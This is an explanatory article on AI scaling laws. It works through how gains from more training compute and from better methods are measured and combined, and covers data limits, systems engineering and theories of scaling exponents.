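# Scale and Algorithmic Improvement: The Two Sources of Progress Under AI Scaling Laws

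## Scaling curves and the two ways to improve on them

In machine learning, a scaling curve or scaling law is a fitted relation between the resources used to train a model and the size of its errors. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, the relation is very regular: every tenfold increase in computation removes roughly the same fraction of the error that can still be removed. Developers can move further along the curve by paying for more computation. They can also shift the curve itself by finding better training methods or better data, so that the same amount of computation yields a better model. Most new models of the past decade have combined the two, and researchers' estimates of how much each has contributed differ by large factors. These estimates use the same few equations, however, and much of the disagreement comes from unstated assumptions in them.

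### Training and what it costs

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. An algorithm called the optimiser then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Large models repeat this process over trillions of tokens.

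Loss measures how well a model predicts text. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and a model's loss is the average over a large body of text. A loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, while a loss of 1.9 corresponds to about 15%. Developers spend heavily on reductions this small because models with lower loss also tend to do better on other tasks.

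The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard way of counting it. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for the whole training run

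C = 6ND

The formula leaves out the compute that depends on the length of the passage the model processes, which was a small part of the total in the models Kaplan and colleagues studied. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI, 2024) lists a matching figure of 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

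### The curve

With training compute C on one axis and loss L on the other, the curve has the form

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

E is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes. Even a perfect reader couldn't fully predict text, because a writer often has several good words to choose from. The floor therefore depends on the data and should be the same for every model that predicts the same text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) collects estimates for web text that range from 1.68 to 2.01.

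The other two constants, a and α, describe the loss above the floor. Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log a − α·log C, which is a straight line on log-log axes. We call the line's steepness, α, the slope and its height, which is set by a, the offset. The slope is small for language models, so scaling reduces loss reliably but slowly. At α = 0.05, doubling compute removes a little over 3% of the loss above the floor.

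Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, retrained leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of their training data, each about twice the size of the last. In every domain, error fell as a power of the amount of data. The measured exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35, whereas existing theory mostly predicted −0.5 or −1, so extra data reduced error much more slowly than expected. The power law held only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With very little data a model did no better than guessing, and with enough data its error would level off.

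Hestness and colleagues plotted their curves against dataset size. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, also plotted curves against parameters and compute. They trained transformers, the neural-network design behind almost all current language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and they found separate power laws for parameters, data and compute, with a compute exponent of about 0.050. Their fits include no floor on the loss, although they note that it must flatten before reaching zero.

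The floor came in with Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a single formula to all of them:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by a finite amount of training. The curve L(C) gives the lowest loss a developer can reach by dividing a compute budget C between N and D. Minimising the loss while holding 6ND equal to C makes N grow as C^(q/(p+q)) and D as C^(p/(p+q)). Both terms then shrink at the same rate, as C^(−pq/(p+q)), so their sum is a single power law in compute. With the fitted values p = 0.34 and q = 0.28, the slope is about 0.154.

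Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With those constants, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for such a model. The floor is 1.69, so the loss on that text could fall by only about 0.25 more by any means.

Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this advice, and their rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more tokens than the rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run. Such models are above the curve by design, so their position is not evidence of poor methods.

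Published slopes vary widely. Kaplan and colleagues report 0.050, Hoffmann and colleagues 0.154, and Gundlach and colleagues 0.093 for a modern transformer. They differ partly because the studies used different text and tokenized it differently, and partly because some fits don't include a floor, the loss that remains however much compute is used. A fit without a floor treats all the loss as removable, so the same improvement is a smaller fraction of the removable loss and the exponent comes out lower. These differences matter because the slope determines how a change in loss converts to a change in compute.

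### What a better method is worth

If a new optimiser lowers the loss by 0.02, it is hard to judge whether that is a large improvement, and harder still to compare it with a gain of three points on a mathematics test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed training compute as a common unit. It defined the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as how much more compute the old method would have needed to match the new one, and treated this gain as a single number for each improvement. Gundlach and colleagues made it a function of scale, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f(C) is 3, the new method needs a third of the compute to match the old one.

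The function follows directly from the two curves. Let the old method have offset a and slope α, and the new one offset a′ and slope β. Both predict the same text, so the floor is the same and cancels. Equal performance then means

a·C^(−α) = a′·(C/f)^(−β)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

When the slopes are equal, the exponent on C is zero and compute drops out. What remains is a constant,

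f = (a/a′)^(1/α)

On log-log axes, the new line is parallel to the old one, a constant horizontal distance away. This kind of improvement is scale-independent, meaning it reduces the compute needed by the same factor for a student with one graphics card as for a company with a hundred thousand.

The exponent 1/α strongly affects how much compute an improvement in method is equivalent to. If the slope is 0.05, the ratio of offsets is raised to the twentieth power, and a method that lowers the loss above the floor by 5% is equivalent to about 2.8x more compute. If the slope is 0.154, the same 5% is equivalent to about 1.4x. Modest improvements in method look enormous in compute terms when the curve is flat, because matching them by scaling takes so much more compute.

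If α = 0.05, a method worth 3x compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 3^(−0.05), or 0.947, at a fixed budget, a cut of about 5%. Keeping the old method and using 10x the compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. Doing both gives 0.947 × 0.891 = 0.844, a cut of about 16%, the same as using 30x the compute with the old method. If a model starts with a loss of 2.00 and the floor is 1.70, this cut brings the loss to about 1.95. A 10x method with 3x the compute would also end at 1.95, so anyone who wants to divide the credit between method and compute needs to know how much compute was used as well as the final loss.

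With unequal slopes the gain depends on scale. Let two methods have slopes of 0.05 and 0.06 and tie at 10^18 FLOP. The exponent 1 − α/β is then one sixth, and the gain of the steeper method grows as the sixth root of compute:

| Compute with the shallower method (FLOP) | Compute with the steeper method for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain f(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^15 | 0.32 |
| 10^18 | 10^18 | 1 |
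| 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^20 | 3.2 |
| 10^24 | 10^23 | 10 |

A laboratory that compared the two methods at 10^15 FLOP would reject the steeper one, because at that scale it needs three times as much compute as the other. At 10^18 FLOP the two methods need the same amount, and at 10^24 FLOP the steeper one needs only a tenth as much. Their slopes differ by only 0.01, which is hard to measure in small experiments. Experiments conflict on whether real improvements change the slope at all. Hestness and colleagues found that better models changed only the offset, while Gundlach and colleagues found at least one architectural change that made the curve steeper.

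Scale dependence also makes the gain ambiguous. The definition above starts from the old method's budget and asks how much compute the new method saves. Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's budget and ask how much extra compute the old one would need. The two answers agree when the curves are parallel, but not for the two methods in the table. Starting from the old method at 10^24 FLOP gives a gain of 10x, while the new method at 10^24 FLOP matches the old one at 1.6 × 10^25, a gain of 16x. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* observes that people often conflate the two directions. It also reports an analysis of image classifiers in which the time for required compute to halve differed by up to a factor of ten, depending on which level of performance the analysts held fixed.

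The size of a gain also depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues looked at Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic, so its gain on those tests was above 20x. That doesn't mean Toolformer was as good overall as a model with 20 times the compute. Controlled experiments rely on loss on a fixed body of text partly because it avoids much of this difficulty, but users care about tasks. If the old method levels off below the performance the new one achieves, no amount of compute will let it catch up, so the gain is undefined at that level.

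### Effective compute

When the compute-equivalent gain is constant, the contributions of scale and method multiply. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) defines effective compute in the usual way, as training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is therefore the compute the reference method would have needed to produce the same model. The idea goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which pointed out that gains from hardware and gains from algorithms multiply.

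Sevilla and Roldán estimate that the training compute of notable AI models grew by 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. A common estimate of software progress, from a statistical study of language models between 2012 and 2023, is about 3x a year. These growth rates also multiply, so effective compute grows by 4.1 × 3, or about 12x a year. At a slope of 0.05, this growth removes about 12% of the loss above the floor each year.

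Because the factors multiply, shares of progress make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where the factors add. Here growth in compute accounts for 56% of the yearly gain and software for 44%. These figures are simplified, since the compute estimate covers notable models of every kind, including image classifiers and game-playing systems, while the software estimate covers only the pretraining of language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 version) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, which would raise the combined yearly gain to 15x and compute's share to about 59%.

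This division depends on f being a single number. With the earlier methods, whose slopes were 0.05 and 0.06, a developer might start with the old method at 10^18 FLOP and end with the new one at 10^24. Actual compute has then grown a millionfold. Effective compute, in units of the old method, has grown about 16 million-fold, because the new method at 10^24 FLOP equals the old one at 1.6 × 10^25. If the developer scaled up first, the later change of method contributed the entire extra factor of 16. If the developer changed methods first, at 10^18 FLOP, where the two methods perform equally, the change contributed nothing and scaling produced all 16 million. Both histories have the same start and end points, and the factor of 16 comes from combining the new method with more compute, so arithmetic alone can't assign it to either one.

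The same effect distorts yearly rates. Suppose every developer adopts the steeper method once and invents nothing more, while compute grows by 4.1x a year. Effective compute, measured in units of the old method, then grows by 4.1^1.2, or 5.4x a year. Dividing out the growth in compute leaves what looks like software progress of 1.3x a year, which lasts only as long as compute keeps growing. Measured in units of the new method, software progress is zero. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a rate of algorithmic progress is meaningless without a reference method. An estimate of 3x a year could describe a steady stream of inventions or a few old inventions whose value rises with scale, and these possibilities imply very different futures.

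### Amodei's account

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, brought the distinction between moving along the curve and shifting it to a wide audience in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released models that came close to American ones at a much lower reported cost. Amodei argued that this was mostly normal progress, though many commentators saw it as a break with the past.

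Amodei first describes moving along the curve, which means spending more on training. In his invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. The second way to improve is to shift the curve by finding what he calls a compute multiplier. A 2x multiplier cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million and that of the 60% model from $100 million to $50 million. He applies the same factor at both levels, which implicitly assumes that the curves are parallel. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds such multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x.

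On his account, better models are so valuable that companies reinvest everything they save from cheaper training and increase their total spending as well. Efficiency and spending have therefore tended to rise together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart in the historical record.

The last item in his account is a change of paradigm, in which developers start to scale something new. His example is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Companies had spent very little on this stage before 2025, so going from $100,000 to $1 million already brought large gains. This stage is better described as a second curve with its own horizontal axis than as a sideways shift of the pretraining curve. Developers were near the start of this second curve, where spending ten times as much was still cheap for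 them.

Amodei guesses that the curve now shifts by perhaps 4x a year. He contrasts this with the 1.68x a year in a paper by his former team at OpenAI. That figure matches the result of Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in classifying images halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019, so the two rates concern different technologies as well as different years. Amodei used the 4x rate to work out what training cost to expect for DeepSeek's V3. At that rate, a year of normal progress makes a model of given quality up to four times cheaper. He estimated that V3 was somewhat worse than the previous year's American models, by the equivalent of 2x in compute, so a training cost about eight times lower than theirs would have been on trend. He adds that such numbers are crude averages that ignore the different strengths of different models.

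His 4x covers more than the software progress in the preceding calculation. Amodei puts money on the horizontal axis, so he counts new generations of chips, and more efficient ways of running a model on a given chip, among the things that shift the curve. If the axis were FLOP, a cheaper chip would let the developer buy more compute but would not shift the curve. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suspects that this leads to double counting. He imagines a company that buys more chips, sees the share of their capacity in use fall from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then restores it to 60% through better engineering. The engineers could reasonably report a 1.5x multiplier. But an outsider who calculates the company's growing compute at a steady 60% has already included that gain, so multiplying the two figures would count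 it twice. Byrnes is guessing at what went into the 4x, since Amodei gives no breakdown. Because of this ambiguity, multiplying 4x by the 4.1x growth in compute does not give a reliable estimate that effective compute grows 16x a year.

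## What counts as raw scale: compute, data and systems engineering

Amodei's 4x is hard to interpret because a developer can get more training compute in several ways, some at no extra cost. Buying chips is clearly scale, but it is less clear how to classify a programming change that makes the same chips finish sooner, or text that one model writes to train another.

### The factors in training compute

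The compute of a training run is a product of four factors:

C = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can perform each second, and utilisation is the share of that peak used for useful training arithmetic. For example, a training run might use 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

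At 30% utilisation, the same chips would have performed only 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time, so raising utilisation to 40% increases compute by a third without more chips or time. Such gains are limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

Epoch AI estimates that, in the largest training runs since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69x a year, the length of runs 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about two fifths of the growth in compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for a quarter. Utilisation grew only about 1.1x a year, an estimate based on just 22 models.

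### How fast the inputs are growing

Most of the latest growth rates come from Epoch AI's trends dashboard. The figure for run length comes from a separate analysis, and the figure for data centres comes from the list of findings in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | since 2020 |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4x | since 2020 |
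| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | since 2023 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | 3.3x | since August 2024 |

Training costs are rising by 3.5x a year. Multiplying this by the gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2x a year, close to the measured growth in compute, although the periods differ. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) earlier put cost growth at 2.4x a year since 2016. It found that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4, and that energy made up only 2–6% of the total. Performance per dollar has improved in bursts, barely changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending.

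Frontier training runs have been growing faster than the world's chip production, which can continue only while they use a small share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI expects that share to rise within a few years, after which the leading companies' compute could not grow much faster than chip production.

Run length also has a limit, which depends on software progress. A developer who starts a run commits to the chips and methods available on that date, and would have better ones by waiting. If chips and software together improve the effective compute a budget buys at a continuous rate g, a run of length T that must end on a fixed date yields effective compute proportional to T·e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI uses rates of 3x a year for software and 1.35x a year for chip price-performance, so g is ln(3 × 1.35),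 or 1.40, and the best length is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months.

On current trends, frontier runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could make up the difference with more chips. Faster software progress would further shorten the optimal run length, so the two sources of progress are not fully independent even in how long runs last.

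### Data quantity

A developer can't put all of this compute into a larger model, because the term for finite data in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula does not shrink as the model grows. Chinchilla's loss exceeds the floor by about 0.25, and the data term accounts for about 0.16 of that. An infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens would remove only a third of the excess.

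At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute. The run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 32 trillion tokens. If compute grows 5x a year, the dataset has to grow about 2.2x a year.

The supply of text grows much more slowly. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that training sets will match the stock of public human-written text in size between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train on more tokens than is compute-optimal. Epoch AI puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

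Today's hardware is enough to reach the lower part of that range. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. A 90-day run using all of it at 40% utilisation would take 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, and the 20-token rule would call for 125 trillion tokens. Training on 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, which is a little over a year's further growth at 5x per year. Small models trained far past the optimum use more tokens for the same compute, so they would reach the limit sooner. The stock excludes private and model-written text, so it limits only one source of training data.

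Developers can also use the same text more than once. One full pass over a dataset is an epoch. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, and worked out how many fresh tokens would have given each the same loss. If U is the number of unique tokens, D the number including repeats, and U_eq the matching number of fresh tokens, the average value of a repeated token is

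η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

If four passes over 10 billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 31 billion, the 30 billion repeated tokens are worth 21 billion fresh ones, so η is 0.7. In the experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeats fell to one half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. The 300 trillion estimate already allows for repetition, so multiplying it by four or five would count the gain from repetition twice.

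With too much repetition, the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this to the loss formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra epochs times the ratio of parameters to unique tokens (N/U), so it is largest for large models on small datasets. They then tested each formula's recommendation for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The original formula, which treats repeats as new text, gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs. Theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, and that model's loss was 0.14 lower.

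With a fixed dataset, more compute eventually stops helping, but it is less certain where that happens. In Chai and Xiong's fit for 500 million unique tokens, loss is lowest at about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP and rises with more compute. But Lovelace and colleagues, with the same number of tokens, still lowered the loss by going from 10^19 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The two groups used different text and training recipes. Lovelace and colleagues also cut the penalty by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. A change of method can therefore make extra compute usable when data is short. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has published a comparable test with trillions of tokens.

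### Systems engineering

Much of the work behind a large training run goes into getting the chips to act as one machine. Training typically takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which hold the parameter itself, its next adjustment and the optimiser's running records. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters therefore needs about 26 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill more than 300 chips before it processed any text.

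Engineers split training across chips in several ways at once. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and different passages to process. After each step, the groups average their adjustments so that the copies stay identical. Tensor parallelism divides a single matrix multiplication among several chips. These chips need very fast links because they must exchange partial results in every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few of the model's layers, and each group passes its results to the next, as on an assembly line.

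Chips in a pipeline sit idle while it fills and empties. If the pipeline has p stages and each batch of text is cut into m pieces, the chips are idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. With 8 stages, that is 47% for 8 pieces and 11% for 56. Cutting the same batch into more pieces doesn't change the training calculation. Making the batch bigger, to get more pieces or to supply more copies of the model, is riskier because, past a certain size, extra passages add little to each update and the loss for a given number of FLOP gets worse.

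Low-precision arithmetic represents numbers with 8 or even 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. The number of operations stays the same, but chips perform them faster (an H100's peak speed doubles from 16 bits to 8) and have less data to move. Rounding errors can raise the loss, so engineers usually keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

Moving data is often the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* defines arithmetic intensity as the amount of calculation per byte moved, which determines whether the processor or the memory limits speed. Standard attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others, had low arithmetic intensity. For a passage of 8,192 tokens, each attention unit wrote a table of 67 million scores to the chip's main memory and then read it back. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, works through the table in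 small blocks that fit in the processor's own fast memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the full table. The output is the same apart from rounding. The method performs slightly more operations, because it recalculates some scores instead of storing them, but it finishes much sooner.

Engineers also have to handle breakdowns. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every 26 minutes. Engineers therefore save the state of the run regularly, detect faulty machines automatically, replace them with spares and restart from the last saved state. If each failure wasted five of those 26 minutes, the cluster would lose about a fifth of its time.

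Systems engineering makes each FLOP cheaper or faster, or makes possible a run that would otherwise not fit in memory or not finish. Apart from the effects of batch size and rounding, it doesn't change the loss reached with a given number of FLOP.

### The choice of axis

Whether such work counts as moving along the curve or shifting it therefore depends on what the horizontal axis measures. A change shifts the curve if it lets a model reach the same loss with less of that quantity.

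| Change | Fewer FLOP needed? | Fewer dollars needed? | Fewer hours needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips of the same kind | No | No | Yes |
| The same chips at a lower price | No | Yes | No |
| FlashAttention or better fault recovery | No | Yes | Yes |
| An optimiser that learns more per FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

FlashAttention lets a developer with fixed chips and a fixed deadline move further along the same scaling curve when the axis is FLOPs, but it shifts the curve when the axis is dollars or hours. Similarly, raising utilisation from 30% to 40% counts as 1.33x more compute on a FLOP axis and as a 1.33x compute multiplier on a dollar axis. Mixing the two descriptions leads to the double counting that Byrnes suspects. Even buying more chips shifts the curve when the axis is hours, so hours are a poor measure for separating scale from method.

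Measuring AI progress in dollars combines more sources of improvement than any other measure. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13x a year over the past five years, about six times as fast as the cost of compute. This figure covers the cost of running a model but not of training it, so a company can lower it through scale alone by spending more to train a small model until it matches a large one. The 13x figure therefore doesn't measure the rate of software progress, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines as reaching the same capabilities with less computation. Software progress in that sense has to be measured in FLOP.

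### Cases that a FLOP axis does not settle

Some models, most commonly mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token. One might have a trillion parameters but use 100 billion at a time. Using the total for N in C = 6ND would then overstate the training compute tenfold and hide the efficiency gain. The active count is the right one for a FLOP axis because it gives roughly the number of operations performed, and any reduction in loss then counts as algorithmic improvement. The gain is smaller in dollars, because the chips still have to store all trillion parameters and send tokens to the right ones.

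Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons between tokens. Unlike FlashAttention, it removes operations, so it shifts a FLOP curve if the loss doesn't get worse. But the 6ND estimate of training compute leaves out these comparisons, so an analyst who relies on it will miss the saving, which is large for long inputs. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the delay before GPT-5.6 begins to answer grows with the square of the input's length, while for Claude 5 models it grows almost in proportion to length. Delay alone isn't enough to determine how much of that difference comes from skipped operations.

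Stability fixes are harder to classify. Large training runs sometimes diverge, meaning that the loss suddenly climbs and does not recover. Developers have found ways to prevent this, such as limiting the size of each adjustment to the model's weights. Suppose the old recipe diverges above 10^25 FLOP and the new one works up to 10^27. Below 10^25 the two may give identical losses, in which case an ablation at that scale would measure a gain of 1x. Above 10^25 the compute-equivalent gain is undefined because the old recipe gives no usable model, so the fix extends the scaling curve without shifting it. In a history based on FLOP, the whole hundredfold increase will be attributed to spending, although the money would have been useless without the fix. This suggests that small ablations understate research's contribution, but they can't show by how much.

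Compute can also go into making data. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, and most of its training compute went into simulating those games. Epoch AI left it and AlphaGo Master out of its trend for frontier models because including them would have distorted the trend line. Language-model developers also have to decide how to count this kind of compute when a large model writes text for a smaller one to learn from. If the large model uses a trillion parameters and the small one has 100 billion, writing each token takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP (2 per parameter) and learning from it takes 6 × 10^11 (6 per parameter). Suppose the new text lets the small model reach a given loss with a third of the training compute. Counting only the small model's training, that is a 3x gain. Including the writing multiplies the compute per token by 4.3, so the method uses more compute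 than it saves. If ten small models learn from the same text, the writing adds only a third to the compute for each, and the gain is about 2.3x. A fair comparison has to include the compute used to generate the text and divide it among all the models that learn from it.

Writing text also uses chips differently from training. To produce each token, a chip must read the model's parameters and the stored record of the conversation from memory, and it does little arithmetic per byte read. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance between arithmetic, memory speed and memory size varies widely among AI agents, depending on the model and the task. Peak FLOP per second is therefore a poor guide to how much of this work a chip can do.

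Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, written for Epoch AI, estimates that the world's installed AI chips could do 4.6x as much inference (running trained models) for AI agents in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Their peak 8-bit compute grew by only 2.6x over the same period. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 4.2x to 5.1x for the growth in inference capacity. The estimate assumes that each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to a stored context of 262,000, so capacity depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. Blackwell chips supplied half of the peak compute but 73% of the inference capacity.

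Peak compute thus understates what the chips could do for this workload by a factor of nearly 1.8. The capacity figures are theoretical, however. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300, one of the newest Blackwell systems, achieved only about half its calculated throughput. The gap between peak compute and inference capacity may also widen more slowly from here. In Epoch AI's model, inference capacity per chip rose 8x from the older H200 to the GB300, and will rise about 2.2x with the next step, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

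## Theory: what sets the slope and the offset

Measuring compute in FLOP determines which improvements shift the scaling curve, but not whether they also make it steeper. An improvement that makes the curve steeper becomes more valuable with scale. Theorists have approached this question by asking why loss follows a power law. Most of their theories concern the separate exponents for parameters and data, which are p and q in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The slope in compute is pq/(p + q), so raising either exponent makes the curve steeper.

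### The dimension of the data

A network receives an image or a passage of text as thousands of numbers, but they don't vary independently. Many researchers think a trained network maps its inputs onto a manifold, a much simpler surface where d numbers are enough to locate any point. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives the scaling exponent from d, the manifold's intrinsic dimension.

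Suppose the manifold is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the network divides it into N smaller cubes, with roughly one parameter for each. If a small cube has side s, then N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d). The crudest network gives one constant answer throughout each small cube. A smooth function changes across the cube by an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s². A better network fits a sloping plane in each cube, which leaves only the function's curvature as error. This error is proportional to s², and its square to s⁴. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, are of this better kind. For them,

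loss above the floor ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

and p = 4/d. The exponent is the same for a language model's loss, because small errors in the predicted probabilities raise the loss in proportion to their square.

This explains why scaling improves models so slowly and for so long. Kaplan and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of about 0.076, which corresponds to d = 53. Making such a model a million times larger would narrow each cube by only 23%.

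The theory worked well for small networks that learned to imitate other networks, where Sharma and Kaplan could set the dimension themselves, but less well for language models. They estimated the dimension of GPT-type models from the distances between neighbouring internal states and got at least 90. This estimate doesn't contradict the theory, which strictly says only that p is at least 4/d, since some functions are unusually easy to approximate. But the match gets worse with a better fit, one that includes a floor. The value of 0.076 comes from a fit without a floor, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34, from a fit with one, would imply a dimension of only about 12.

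Bahri, Dyer and colleagues tested what the exponent depends on in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) by altering sets of labelled images. Merging the labels into broader categories left the data exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it a lot. The exponent seems to depend mainly on the inputs, and much less on the labels the network is trained to predict.

### Spectra and skills

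A second account uses random-feature models. These are networks whose internal features stay fixed at random values, so that training adjusts only the final layer. Learning is then a linear regression, which theorists can solve. The features vary more in some directions than in others, and the list of these variances, from largest to smallest, is the spectrum. Suppose the i-th variance is proportional to i^(−(1+r)) and a model with N parameters learns the first N directions. The remaining loss is proportional to the sum of the rest:

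Σ i^(−(1+r)) over i > N ≈ N^(−r)/r

So p = r, and Bahri and colleagues obtain the same exponent for data. They also connect the spectrum to the manifold's dimension d. For equally smooth functions, the variances fall faster when d is lower, which again makes the exponent proportional to 1/d.

The same sum appears in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), with skills in place of directions. They assume that predicting text takes a great many separate skills, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers, and that a model either has a skill or lacks it. If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(1+r)), and models learn the most common skills first, then the loss of a model with n skills exceeds the floor by an amount proportional to n^(−r). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so p =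 r.

The exponent for data is different. If a model needs the same number of examples to learn each skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D tokens has a frequency proportional to 1/D. Then n grows as D^(1/(1+r)), and q = r/(1+r). Hoffmann and colleagues' p of 0.34 therefore predicts a q of 0.25, below their fitted value of 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory also usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

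Michaud and colleagues trained networks on an artificial problem made up of 500 subtasks. As predicted, the loss on each subtask dropped suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss on a few tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, so most predictions would have to draw on several skills at once.

### Why better methods might change only the offset

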